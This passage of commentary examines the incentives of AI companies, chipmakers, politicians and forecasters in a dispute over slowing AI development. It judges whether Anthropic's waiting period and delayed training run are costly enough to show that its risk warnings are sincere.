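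Nearly everyone in the dispute has something to gain. A slowdown could preserve Anthropic's lead, and warnings about its models' power also advertise them. Its leaked prospectus mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk there, so the warning is neither pure marketing nor a measured forecast. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors in the same week. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if its customers trained models more slowly, and any company that is behind has to move fast to catch up. Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as part of his legacy. The AI Futures Project sells no models, but it made its name by forecasting that AI would arrive very soon.

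None of these interests makes anyone wrong. Huang would have the same reason to oppose a slowdown whether it was wise or foolish. But they do make a statement weaker evidence when the speaker gives up nothing by making it, so Anthropic's waiting period and delayed training run count for more than its essays. Even those steps may have been a small sacrifice. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% on the morning it announced them. One morning's trading is a noisy measure, but it gives no sign that investors expected the steps to hurt the company much. Anthropic would give much better evidence of its sincerity if it adopted the 60 to 90 days it recommends for everyone without waiting for a law to require it.
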